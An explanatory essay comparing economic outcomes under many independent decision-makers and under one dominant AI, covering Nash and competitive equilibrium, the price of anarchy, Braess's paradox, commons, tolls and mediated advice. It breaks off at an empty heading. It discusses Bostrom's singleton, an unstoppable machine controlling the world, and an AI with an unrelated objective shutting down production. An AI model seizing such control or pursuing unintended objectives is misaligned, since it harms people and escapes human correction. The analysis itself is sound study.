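# One dominant AI or many independent decision-makers: how economic equilibrium changes

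## Equilibrium among many and choice by one

Economics mostly explains prices, output and incomes as the joint result of many separate decisions. Shoppers, workers and firms each pursue their own ends, and nobody controls the overall result. Economists look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no one has a reason to act differently. If one advanced AI made most of those decisions, or shaped them so strongly that they were no longer separate, this method would no longer fit, because a decision-maker that controls every choice has nobody else's reactions to predict. The outcome would depend instead on what the AI was trying to achieve, how much it knew and whether anyone could stop it.

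AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made the question practical. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that modern economics rests on theorems about rational people pursuing their own interests, and ask what happens to its predictions when machines take part in the market. In their view, AI systems do optimise, but nobody can be sure what they are optimising, because developers cannot specify a goal completely, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract.

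### Nash equilibrium

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, studied players who choose independently, with no communication and no coalitions. Each player has a set of available actions, and a payoff for every combination of everybody's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each decision-maker, from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. Write $s_i$ for player i's choice, $s_{-i}$ for the choices of all the others and $u_i$ for i's payoff. Then $s$ is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative $t_i$,

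$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}).$$

Nash proved that at least one such point exists in any game with finitely many players and actions, as long as players may randomise.

An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In one of Nash's examples, which has the structure later known as the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between two actions. If both choose their first action, each gets 1. If both choose their second, each loses 1. If they differ, the player who chose the second action gets 10 and the other loses 10. The second action is better for each player whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both choose it and lose 1. In another example, both players get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone, though Nash marks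 it as unstable.

The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that no adjustment process meeting a short list of reasonable requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. It's safer to treat an equilibrium as one place behaviour might end up.

### Competitive equilibrium and the welfare theorems

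In a large market, almost everyone watches prices rather than what particular other people are doing. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which supply equals demand while every buyer and seller treats prices as given. *General Equilibrium* (Levin, 2006) starts with an economy without production. Each person owns a bundle of goods, can sell it at market prices, and buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. The prices are equilibrium prices if total demand for each good equals the amount in existence.

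Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that equilibrium prices exist under fairly general conditions for an economy with both production and exchange. According to Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, both men read Nash's proof and saw that something similar must work for markets, and Debreu added an imaginary "price player" who sets prices in response to demand. Real markets have no such player, which is a weak spot in the theory. Levin sees no particular reason to expect prices to reach equilibrium without strong assumptions, and gives an example with two people and two goods in which three price ratios (1/2, 1 and 2) all clear the market.

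An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. This standard is weak because, as Levin points out, an outcome may meet it even when one person owns everything.

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Geanakoplos considers its proof the most important argument in neoclassical economics. If another division of the goods made one person better off and nobody worse off, that person's new bundle would cost more than their income at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least their income, for much the same reason. The new division would therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But combined income equals the value of all the goods, so the new division would need more of some good than exists.

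This result assumes very little about people's tastes (roughly, that more is better). The demanding assumptions are that everyone faces the same prices, that nobody can change them, and that there is a market for everything people care about. An externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser, violates the last assumption, known as complete markets. Geanakoplos credits Arrow with making clear that the inefficiency of pollution, for example, comes from the lack of a market in which polluters have to buy the right to pollute.

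By the second welfare theorem, the converse of the first, any Pareto-efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium, given the right prices and starting distribution of wealth. The theorem requires convexity. For consumers, this means roughly that they like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and for firms it rules out increasing returns to scale. Someone must also redistribute the wealth, perhaps on a very large scale, and Levin thinks this limits the theorem's practical use.

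Textbook economics assumes, usually without saying so, that buyers buy what they want. AI shopping agents weaken that assumption because they work from an imperfect picture of their owners' preferences. Hadfield and Koh distinguish a direct loss, where the owner gets a basket they like less, from an indirect loss, where prices stop reflecting what people want. The indirect loss disappears if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes are not independent when many shoppers rely on one model.

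An earlier draft of Hadfield and Koh's chapter also describes a harsher case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. If buyers can't reliably spot the defective ones, which mostly make more machines, human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium. The price system fails in that model even though everyone is still trading and no single AI takes control, so keeping many decision-makers doesn't guarantee a good outcome for humans either.

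### The planner's problem

The planner's problem is the choice of the best feasible outcome by a single decision-maker with a stated objective. In Levin's version the planner gives each person i a weight $\beta_i$ and maximises

$$\sum_i \beta_i u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the bundle that person i receives, without using more of any good than exists. Each set of positive weights picks out a Pareto-efficient allocation, and under the usual assumptions varying the weights traces out essentially all of them.

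The competitive equilibrium is among these solutions. A planner would choose it if each person's weight were one divided by their marginal utility of income (how much an extra dollar is worth to them). An extra dollar is usually worth less to the rich. So if one is willing to compare utilities between people, a competitive market gives the same result as a planner who weights the rich heavily, although nobody chose this implicit objective.

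This imaginary planner already knows everyone's preferences and every resource, and Friedrich Hayek's objection to planning was that no central body could ever collect that knowledge. Leave the objection aside for the moment and the formal change is simple. For a game with n players, n conditions have to hold at once, each about a different player's payoff and each taking the other players' choices as fixed. A sole decision-maker, meaning an AI that selects the whole outcome so that no other party makes a strategic choice, solves one problem:

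$$\max_s W(s).$$

$W$ is the objective the sole decision-maker tries to maximise, including whose interests count and how much. We no longer have to ask whether people will reach an equilibrium, or which one. The only difficulty left is what $W$ contains. In Nash's dilemma, a sole decision-maker that adds up both players' payoffs picks payoffs of 1 and 1. One that counts only the first player's payoff picks 10 and −10, which leaves the second player much worse off than the equilibrium did.

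### One market under different control

In a numerical example of a small market, buyers will take Q units in total at a price of P = 120 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Identical firms choose their quantities at the same time, and the price then adjusts so that everything sells. Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced this model in 1838.

A firm making $q$ units earns $q(100 - Q)$, its quantity times the margin of price over cost. One more unit brings in that margin, 100 − Q, but it also pushes the price down by 1 on the $q$ units that the firm was selling anyway. The firm stops where the two effects balance, at $q = 100 - Q$. With n identical firms Q equals $nq$, which gives

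$$Q = \frac{100n}{n+1}, \qquad P = 20 + \frac{100}{n+1}.$$

According to the textbook chapter *6.2 Competition on Quantity*, n firms together produce n/(n+1) of the perfectly competitive output, and the price falls towards cost as n grows. In *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, Osborne similarly justifies treating firms as price-takers by pointing out that in a market with many similar firms, a change in any one firm's output barely moves the price.

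With nine firms, each makes 10, so total output is 90 and the price is 30. This is an equilibrium because, when the other eight make 80 in total, a firm earns 100 by making 10 but only 99 by making 9 or 11. Each firm ignores how much its own output reduces the other eight firms' revenue. Producers know this problem well. The same textbook chapter opens with the president of the Italian wine association pleading in 2025 for smaller harvests because "producing more does not mean earning more". Buyers, however, gain from the larger output because it lowers the price.

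In the table, buyers' surplus is the most buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid, and total surplus is buyers' surplus plus profit.

| Who sets output | Objective | Output | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate firms | Each its own profit | 90 | 30 | 4,050 | 900 | 4,950 |
| Two separate firms | Each its own profit | 66.7 | 53.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 4,444 |
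| One decision-maker | Profit | 50 | 70 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| One decision-maker | Total surplus | 100 | 20 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Single control gives either the highest or the lowest total surplus in the table, depending on the objective. The coordination gain is the improvement under a stated objective from choosing actions jointly instead of separately. It is 50 if the objective is total surplus and 1,600 if the objective is profit. When profit is the objective, buyers lose 2,800, so total surplus falls by 1,200. Coordination could add little to total surplus because the nine competing firms were already within 1% of the planner's result (a price of anarchy of about 1.01).

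A single decision-maker's objective can also lie between maximizing profit and maximizing total surplus. If it sells at one price and counts a dollar to buyers as worth $w$ dollars of profit, with $w$ between 0 and 1, it produces 100/(2 − w). This matches the output of the two firms at w = 1/2 and of the nine firms at w = 8/9. In general, n competing firms produce as much as a monopolist with w = 1 − 1/n. Surplus can also fall below 3,750, since an AI with some unrelated objective might shut the factories and reduce it to zero.

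People deciding whether to hand over control may not know which objective the AI would have. If it will maximise total surplus with probability p, and profit otherwise, expected surplus is 3,750 + 1,250p. This is higher than the surplus with nine competing firms only if p is above 0.96. With two firms, the threshold is about 0.56. The exact numbers are specific to this toy market, but in general, the worse the independent decision-makers are doing, the less sure people have to be of the AI's objective.

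Even the profit-maximiser in the table does not have full control, because buyers can refuse to pay its price of 70. If it could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would produce all 100 units. Total surplus would then be 5,000, the same as under the planner, but the AI's owner would keep all of it and buyers would get nothing.

### Sole decision-maker, dominant player, common adviser

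People who talk about "one AI running the economy" often conflate three arrangements that need different analytical tools. In the first, the AI is the sole decision-maker, so there is no game. In the market above, it would set the output of all nine factories, and nobody else could respond strategically.

A dominant player is an AI powerful enough to move prices or terms by itself, while others still choose for themselves. For example, it might run one very large factory while eight small owners watch its price and decide how much to sell. Economists call this price leadership. It's still a game, because the AI has to predict what the small owners will do, and their freedom to sell more limits how far it can raise the price.

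A common adviser is one AI or algorithm that many separate parties use to make their own decisions. Suppose all nine owners keep their factories and consult the same AI. If it tells each owner how best to respond to the other eight, making 10 units each remains an equilibrium. If it tells each to make 5.6 units, joint profit rises to the monopoly level, about 278 per owner. But an owner who made 27.8 units while the others followed the advice would earn about 772. The adviser can therefore hold the price at 70 only if something, such as the prospect of later retaliation, deters owners from deviating. A sole decision-maker needs no such deterrent because it has no separate owners to persuade.

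Even if every agent in an economy runs on one model, the agents don't necessarily act as one decision-maker. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which nine agents running on the same model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition each agent's prompt contained a different number, in another all nine agents saw the same number, and in a third there was no number. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6.00 with no number and 5.12 with a common number. With Gemini the figures were 7.25, 5.04 and 5.50. Different numbers didn't help Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option in every condition.

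Giving agents individual numbers instead of a common one improved the split within each group but hardly changed the overall share of requests going to each option. A planner would have assigned each agent to an option. Copies with identical inputs cannot do this themselves, because any reason for one of them to go left is a reason for all of them to go left. The best they can do is randomise with the same probabilities and accept some collisions. Even agents that share a model and a goal therefore need either a difference between them or a channel through which they can agree. *Worse Together* (2026) deals with related breakdowns in teams where the agents also serve different users.

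### Bostrom's singleton

The best-known account of control by one decision-maker at the largest scale is a philosophy paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

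A singleton is a broader concept than a sole decision-maker. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed in daily life. Such a singleton would set the rules, but people could go on trading and competing within them, and the equilibrium concepts of Nash and of Arrow and Debreu would still describe most of what they did.

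Bostrom argues that any singleton could solve global coordination problems that may be unsolvable while there are many independent powers at the top level. He lists arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that would use up shared resources. He adds evolutionary pressures towards outcomes nobody wants, which a singleton could redirect by changing what gets rewarded. His last example is extreme inequality, where one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest. He concedes that this example also counts against singletons, since the group with the lead might itself become one. The argument is therefore stronger for a singleton that people set up beforehand on fair terms.

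The arms-race argument has the structure of Nash's dilemma. Each side arms regardless of what the other does, both end up worse off, and an agency that controls both sides can choose the better outcome. But the nine firms also had a coordination problem, from their own point of view, and the profit-maximiser solved it at the buyers' expense. A singleton's ability to solve coordination problems benefits whoever's objective it serves. Bostrom acknowledges that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket".

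Bostrom also describes how a world of many states can correct a ruinous economic system without a planner. A state with such a system may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Its people may emigrate, better technology may arrive from abroad, and reformers may copy more successful societies. None of these pressures would work against a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

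His paths to a singleton include a decisive breakthrough by one agency. Hadfield and Koh focus instead on the size of firms. Economists since the 1930s have argued that one big firm doesn't produce everything because it is costly to coordinate people, who can pass on only so much information and mostly dislike work. AI agents can share information almost instantly, developers may be able to design them not to shirk, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. The chapter cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones spread across many industries.

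A few large firms are still players in a game, and buyers can lose from having fewer of them. In the market above, going from nine firms to two lowers total surplus from 4,950 to 4,444 if costs stay the same. If the merged firms' AI cut the cost of a unit from 20 to about 14.5, total surplus would return to 4,950. A single profit-maximising firm would have to bring the cost down to about 5 to reach the same total.

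## Costs that independent decision-makers impose on each other

A single decision-maker can improve on independent choices only when those choices affect other people. Without these effects, called externalities, each person would already be doing what was best for them, and a planner with the same information couldn't make anyone better off. Economists and computer scientists have studied externalities most closely in road traffic, where every car on a busy road slows the cars around it and drivers rarely consider that delay when they pick a route.

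### Pigou's two roads

The usual example is named after the economist Arthur Pigou. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites his 1920 work as an early recognition that selfish choices can be wasteful. In the example, two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide one takes an hour however many cars are on it. The narrow one takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, everybody takes it, and every trip takes an hour.

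A planner who wanted the shortest average trip would choose $x$ to minimise

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1,$$

which is smallest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, so the average is 45 minutes. Independent choice costs 60/45, or 4/3, of what the planner could achieve.

No driver has a longer trip under the planner's arrangement, and half of them have a much shorter one. It still falls apart once drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can save 30 minutes by switching. The switch costs the other drivers, taken together, as much as it saves the one who switches. In general, if a road takes $t(x)$ when it carries traffic $x$, one more car adds

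$$t(x) + x\,t'(x)$$

to total travel time. The driver of that car experiences the first term. The second, the extra delay to everyone already on the road, is the externality. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, point out that the second term is essentially the only difference between the two traffic patterns: the best one takes it into account and the equilibrium ignores it.

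### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss. It is a ratio showing how much worse the worst equilibrium of independent choices is than the best outcome a planner could impose, so a value of 1 means no loss. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in a 1999 conference paper, under the name "coordination ratio", and published the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria*, in 2009. They wanted to separate the effects of lacking coordination from those of lacking information or computing power. An AI might reduce all three, but the price of anarchy measures only the first.

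Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the loss when people do not coordinate. Earlier research had used the best equilibrium, which people may need some coordination to find. Suppose two people each send one unit of data over either of two identical links, and the outcome is measured by the load on the busier link. If they take different links, that load is 1, which is both an equilibrium and the best possible outcome. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, that is also an equilibrium, but they choose the same link half the time and the expected load is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links, the expected load in the worst equilibrium is never more than 3/2 times the optimum, however many users there are.

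The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* defines the centralised solution as one in which each agent "is told exactly what to do and must do so". The planner in this comparison makes every decision and already knows every trip and every delay, so the price of anarchy is an upper limit on what centralising the decisions could gain. Any mistakes the planner made would reduce that gain.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if every road has a linear delay $ax + b$, where $x$ is the traffic on the road and $a$ and $b$ are not negative, then total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, whatever the size or shape of the network. Pigou's example reaches this limit.

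The proof compares equilibrium traffic with a pattern that has half as many cars on every road. Total travel time on a road with $x$ cars is $ax^2 + bx$, so one more car adds $2ax + b$. If $x$ is the equilibrium traffic, then at half that traffic one more car adds $ax + b$, which is each driver's travel time at equilibrium. Drivers at equilibrium use only the quickest routes, so the halved pattern uses only the routes where an extra car adds the least total travel time. This makes it the best way to route half the cars. Let $C$ be total travel time at equilibrium. The halved pattern takes at least $C/4$. Each remaining car, whatever its route, adds at least its equilibrium travel time, so together they add at least $C/2$. Any routing of all the cars therefore takes at least $3C/4$.

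The theorem depends heavily on delays rising linearly with traffic. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes $x^{10}$ hours, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full and then jams. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour. A planner would send about a fifth of the drivers to the wide road, which would cut the trip for the rest to under six minutes, and the ratio of independent to planned travel time would be about 3.5. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) has formulas that give ratios of about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones. The ratio grows without limit as the power rises. Even in these cases, Roughgarden and Tardos found that independent drivers never spend more time in total than a planner would need to route twice as many cars.

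### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can make every trip take longer. Dietrich Braess published an example in 1968, and *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation. Two routes connect a start and a destination. Each has a bottleneck and a long stretch, with the bottleneck at the beginning of one route and at the end of the other. Suppose that with $x$ thousand cars, the bottleneck takes $10x$ minutes and the long stretch takes $50 + x$. Six thousand cars split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

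Now a link that takes $10 + x$ minutes opens from the end of the first bottleneck to the start of the second. The first driver to use it goes through both bottlenecks, skips both long stretches and arrives in 70 minutes. Others follow until each of the three routes carries two thousand cars. Each bottleneck then carries four thousand cars and takes 40 minutes, and every trip takes 92 minutes. No driver can save time by changing route alone, although every trip was shorter before the link opened.

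A planner who controlled the cars would leave the link empty. Without that control, the authorities would do better to close it, though only at this level of traffic. With two thousand cars, the link shortens every trip from 61 minutes to 52, and with twenty thousand, nobody uses it. *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand* (2023) stresses this dependence on traffic. It also notes that detecting the paradox in a network is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every large network), even when delays rise linearly with traffic.

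Road closures that shorten the average trip may not be rare. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, simulated traffic on maps of principal roads in three cities. With 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common, closing any one of six of the 246 road segments would have shortened the average trip. They found seven such segments in London and twelve in New York. Each simulation had only one origin and one destination, so the same closures might delay drivers going elsewhere.

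### How much time drivers lose in practice

A bound such as 4/3 describes the loss in the worst possible network rather than the typical loss. When roads are nearly empty, drivers hardly delay each other and the ratio is close to 1. Youn and colleagues found that in random networks with linear delays, the ratio also returns towards 1 in very heavy traffic, because drivers and planner then spread cars over the roads in the same proportions. The loss peaks between these extremes, and for their Boston trip it reached 30% at a realistic volume of traffic.

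Probably the most useful estimate for whole cities comes from *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016), which used billions of mobile phone records to infer morning rush-hour trips in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. For the same trips, it compared the equilibrium, in which each driver takes their own fastest route, with the routes that would minimise total travel time. Selfish routing accounted for 15–30% of the minutes lost to congestion, or 2.1 minutes per commuter in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio. Most of the congestion would remain even under perfect routing, because the cities had too many cars for their roads. The travel times came from a model that tended to overestimate them compared with an online map service.

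Unlike in Pigou's example, central routing in these cities would lengthen some drivers' trips for other people's benefit. More drivers would gain than lose, and tens of thousands of vehicles could save ten minutes. Drivers would need only a little concern for others to get much of the gain. In a small test network, drivers who gave the delay they caused others one tenth of the weight of their own time achieved almost 40% of the possible saving.

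Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) estimated a price of anarchy of about 1.5 for highways in eastern Massachusetts, averaged over the evening peaks of April 2012, with some days above 2.2 in one part of the network. The method assumes that the observed traffic was at equilibrium and infers the delay curves from it, so errors in those curves carry over into the ratio. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) estimated 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore students who carried sensors to school. But it compared their trips with the fastest ones Google Directions offered a single traveller, not with the trips a planner would arrange for everybody, so the figure probably reflects individual travellers' mistakes more than a lack of coordination.

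Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, warns that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if people reach an equilibrium, and extends many of them to people who are still learning from experience. Commuters do seem to settle on a route. About 94% of the Singapore students who always used the same kind of transport kept to the same route. But learning doesn't necessarily lead to the equilibrium. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes work in which self-interested learning algorithms did significantly better in Braess's network than perfectly rational drivers would.

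### The same game on a lake and in a market

Fishing has much the same structure as traffic. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people call overfishing to the sea's lack of economic rent, which is income beyond the cost of fishing. Rent disappears because nobody owns the fish, so nobody gains by leaving them in the water.

Suppose nine boats share a lake. An hour of fishing costs 20 and brings in fish worth 120 − Q, where Q is the total hours that all the boats fish, because the more they fish, the harder fish are to find. A boat that fishes for $q$ hours then earns

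$$q(100 - Q).$$

At equilibrium, each of the nine boats fishes for 10 hours and earns 100, for a total of 900. If one boat cut back by an hour, it would lose 1 and the other eight would gain 80 in total. A single manager would choose total hours Q to maximise $Q(100 - Q)$, which gives 50 hours and earnings of 2,500. With n independent boats, total earnings are $10{,}000n/(n+1)^2$, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and this is the loss of rent that Gordon described.

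This game has the same numbers as the one the nine firms played in their market, with hours in place of output. But joint control affects people outside the game very differently in the two cases.

| | Nine separate decision-makers | One profit-maximising manager |
|---|---|---|
| Lake: hours fished | 90 | 50 |
| Lake: profit | 900 | 2,500 |
| Lake: value of fish landed | 2,700 | 3,500 |
| Market: output | 90 | 50 |
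| Market: profit | 900 | 2,500 |
| Market: buyers' surplus | 4,050 | 1,250 |

An extra hour of fishing on the lake wastes effort and leaves fewer fish for the other boats, which economists call a technological externality. A single manager who removes it lands more fish in fewer hours, which makes society richer without hurting the people who eat fish. In the market, an extra unit of output hurts the other firms only by lowering the price, and buyers gain what those firms lose on their existing sales. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Removing it moves money from buyers to sellers, and some value is lost because buyers go without units that were worth more to them than they cost to make.

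The price of anarchy depends on whose gains are counted. It is 2,500/900, or about 2.8, for the firms alone, and about 1.01 for firms and buyers together. An AI that managed the nine boats and one that managed the nine factories could run identical code and earn identical profits, so an observer could not tell from the profits that one was conserving fish while the other was overcharging customers. Coordination reliably benefits only those whose gains are included in the AI's objective. Outsiders may benefit too, as on the lake, but only by luck. If the lake were a town's only source of fish, its manager would have a reason to hold back fish as well as effort, and conservation would be mixed with overcharging.

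Even after deciding whose losses count, an analyst must decide how to compare them. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) examines tolls in a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips. As the toll rose, the measured price of anarchy tended to rise and then fall, but the toll at which it peaked depended on how the analysis compared losses between groups of road users. The best policy therefore depended on an ethical judgement as well as on the traffic.

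### Tolls, property rights and bargaining

Charging people for the harm they do to others, as Pigou proposed, can also capture these gains without central command. Roughgarden and Tardos use a long-known result that the best traffic pattern is the equilibrium that would arise if drivers experienced $t(x) + x\,t'(x)$ on each road instead of $t(x)$. A toll equal to $x\,t'(x)$ has that effect. On Pigou's narrow road, the right toll is worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. Half the drivers pay it and arrive in 30 minutes, the other half take the free road, and no one wants to switch.

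With the toll included, though, each driver's cost is still equivalent to 60 minutes. The whole gain is in the toll revenue. If the authorities share it equally, each driver gets back the equivalent of 15 minutes, but if they keep it, the drivers are no better off. Youn and colleagues make the same point about a standard formula for road delays.

To set the toll, the authorities need to know how many cars are on each road, how steeply delay rises with traffic, and roughly what people's time is worth. They also need a way to charge every car. They don't need to know where anyone is going or why. A planner would have to decide which half of the drivers deserved the fast road. With a toll, a driver who is late for a flight can pay to use it, and one with time to spare can take the other road.

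A fee of about 44 per hour would also work on the lake. The nine boats would fish for 50 hours in total, and the lake's income would nearly triple to 2,500. But 2,222 of that would go to whoever collected the fee, and boat owners might oppose it because their combined profit would fall from 900 to 278.

Property rights would make the fishers much better off. If a regulator capped fishing at 50 hours in total and gave each of the nine boats tradable permits for an equal share, each boat would earn 278 instead of 100. The regulator would need to know enough biology to choose the cap and have enough inspectors to catch boats fishing without permits. It wouldn't need to know which crews were the most skilful, because those crews would buy permits from the others. The whole lake could instead have one owner, who would choose 50 hours without regulation. This is also single control, but over only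 one lake among many, so buyers could still get fish elsewhere. Both arrangements require someone to keep outsiders away, which is easier with a fenced pasture than with fish that swim across borders.

The boat owners might also reach an agreement by themselves. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people with clear rights will negotiate an efficient outcome without a tax or a regulator if bargaining takes little time or money. If the nine owners agreed to split 50 hours equally, they would earn as much as they would with permits. But each would earn more by staying out while the others signed. If eight owners acted as one and the ninth stayed out, the ninth would earn 1,111 and the other eight only 139 each. And if all nine signed, each would gain by secretly fishing more, just as a factory owner would by ignoring the common adviser.

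Bargaining requires everyone's participation, a way to verify what each party does, and a penalty for cheating. The crews of a few boats on a small lake might manage that, but six thousand commuters could not renegotiate their routes every morning. Firms that strike this kind of bargain form a cartel, which competition law generally forbids because the buyers who would pay higher prices have no part in making the agreement.

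## Coordinating people who keep their own information and choices

An AI that cannot give orders can still coordinate people by advising them. Sometimes advice is enough, because everyone would do their part if they knew the others would do theirs. More often, someone can gain by ignoring the advice or misinforming the adviser. These incentives limit what any adviser can achieve, however intelligent it is.

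### Choosing among several equilibria

Suppose one company is considering building a steelworks and another a railway to serve it. If both build, each earns 5. A company that builds alone loses 3, and one that doesn't build gets 0. Both building is an equilibrium, but so is neither building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

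If a company thinks the other company will build with probability p, it expects to earn 5p − 3(1 − p) by building, which is positive when p is above 3/8. An adviser that both companies trust can tell them to build. As long as each company believes that the other trusts the adviser too, each expects the other to go ahead, and neither wants to back out. The adviser needs no power to punish or pay anyone, and a planner in full control could do no better.

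Advice is more contentious when people prefer different equilibria. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two companies whose AI agents will negotiate in either ordinary language or a structured format. If both choose language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. In a third equilibrium, both randomise, and their expected combined payoff is only 11/6, compared with 8 when their choices match. An adviser could toss a coin to select the format and tell both companies the result. Each would then have an expected payoff of 4, and neither would gain by departing from the announced format.

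The adviser could also promise a bonus of 8 to any company that chooses language when the other does not. If the companies believed the promise, language would be the better choice for each whatever the other did, so both would choose it and the adviser would never have to pay.

Widely used AI systems could have this kind of influence without anyone planning it. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model AI as a consultant that can only send messages to its user, who makes every decision that matters. They suggest that reliance on such consultants might affect which equilibrium a population reaches. Even with no power to command, an adviser that always recommended language would leave one company 2 better off and the other 2 worse off than an adviser that always recommended the structured format.

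### Advice that people want to follow

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, analyses coordination by imagining a trustworthy mediator. Everyone privately reports what they know to the mediator, who then privately recommends an action to each person. Since people can lie or disobey, the mediator's plan must give them an incentive to report truthfully and follow the recommendations. Economists call the problem of getting people to be honest adverse selection, and the problem of getting them to obey moral hazard.

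Obedience is easiest to study when nobody has private information to report. The mediator picks a combination of actions $s$ with probability $\pi(s)$ and tells each player only their own part, $s_i$. The plan is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no player can gain by doing something else after hearing their recommendation. For every player i, every recommendation $s_i$ and every alternative $t_i$,

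$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(s_i, s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(t_i, s_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

Any Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do some plans that players choosing independently could not carry out.

The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then gives an expected 6(2/3) + 2(1/3), and driving on gives 7(2/3), both of which equal 14/3, or about 4.67.

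Now suppose a mediator tells both drivers to swerve with probability $x$, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen by a coin toss, to swerve and the other to keep going. A driver who hears "keep going" knows that the other will swerve, and is happy to obey. A driver who hears "swerve" doesn't know what the other has heard, and will obey if

$$6x + 2 \cdot \frac{1-x}{2} \ge 7x,$$

which means that $x$ can be at most 1/2. At that limit, each driver expects 6(1/2) + 2(1/4) + 7(1/4) = 5.25. This is the best symmetric result that advice can produce. A mediator that controlled both cars would make both drivers swerve every time and give each of them 6, so the need for obedience costs each driver 0.75.

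This plan works only if the mediator keeps each driver's instruction secret from the other. A driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would keep going and get 7 instead of 6. If the mediator announced its instructions publicly, it could choose only among the game's Nash equilibria, and treating the drivers equally would then give each at most 4.67.

Even secret advice cannot change what people do when each has one action that is better whatever the others do. In Nash's dilemma from the opening section, no player would follow advice to take the first action, because the second always gives a higher payoff. A coordinator who wants players to take the first action has to change the payoffs.

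Changing people's incentives can be expensive. In an example of Myerson's, a project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time if the manager is diligent, but only a quarter of the time if the manager abuses the position to get hidden benefits worth 30. The investors can see whether the project succeeded but not how the manager behaved. Diligence raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the manager only if success leaves them at least 120 better off than failure.

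Investors must therefore pay a manager with no savings 120 for a success, or 60 on average. But even with a diligent manager, the project's expected profit before pay is only 20, so the investors would lose 40 on average. They profit only if the manager can put up more than 40 as collateral. A worthwhile project may therefore never start because no suitable manager can provide that much.

### Reports that people want to make truthfully

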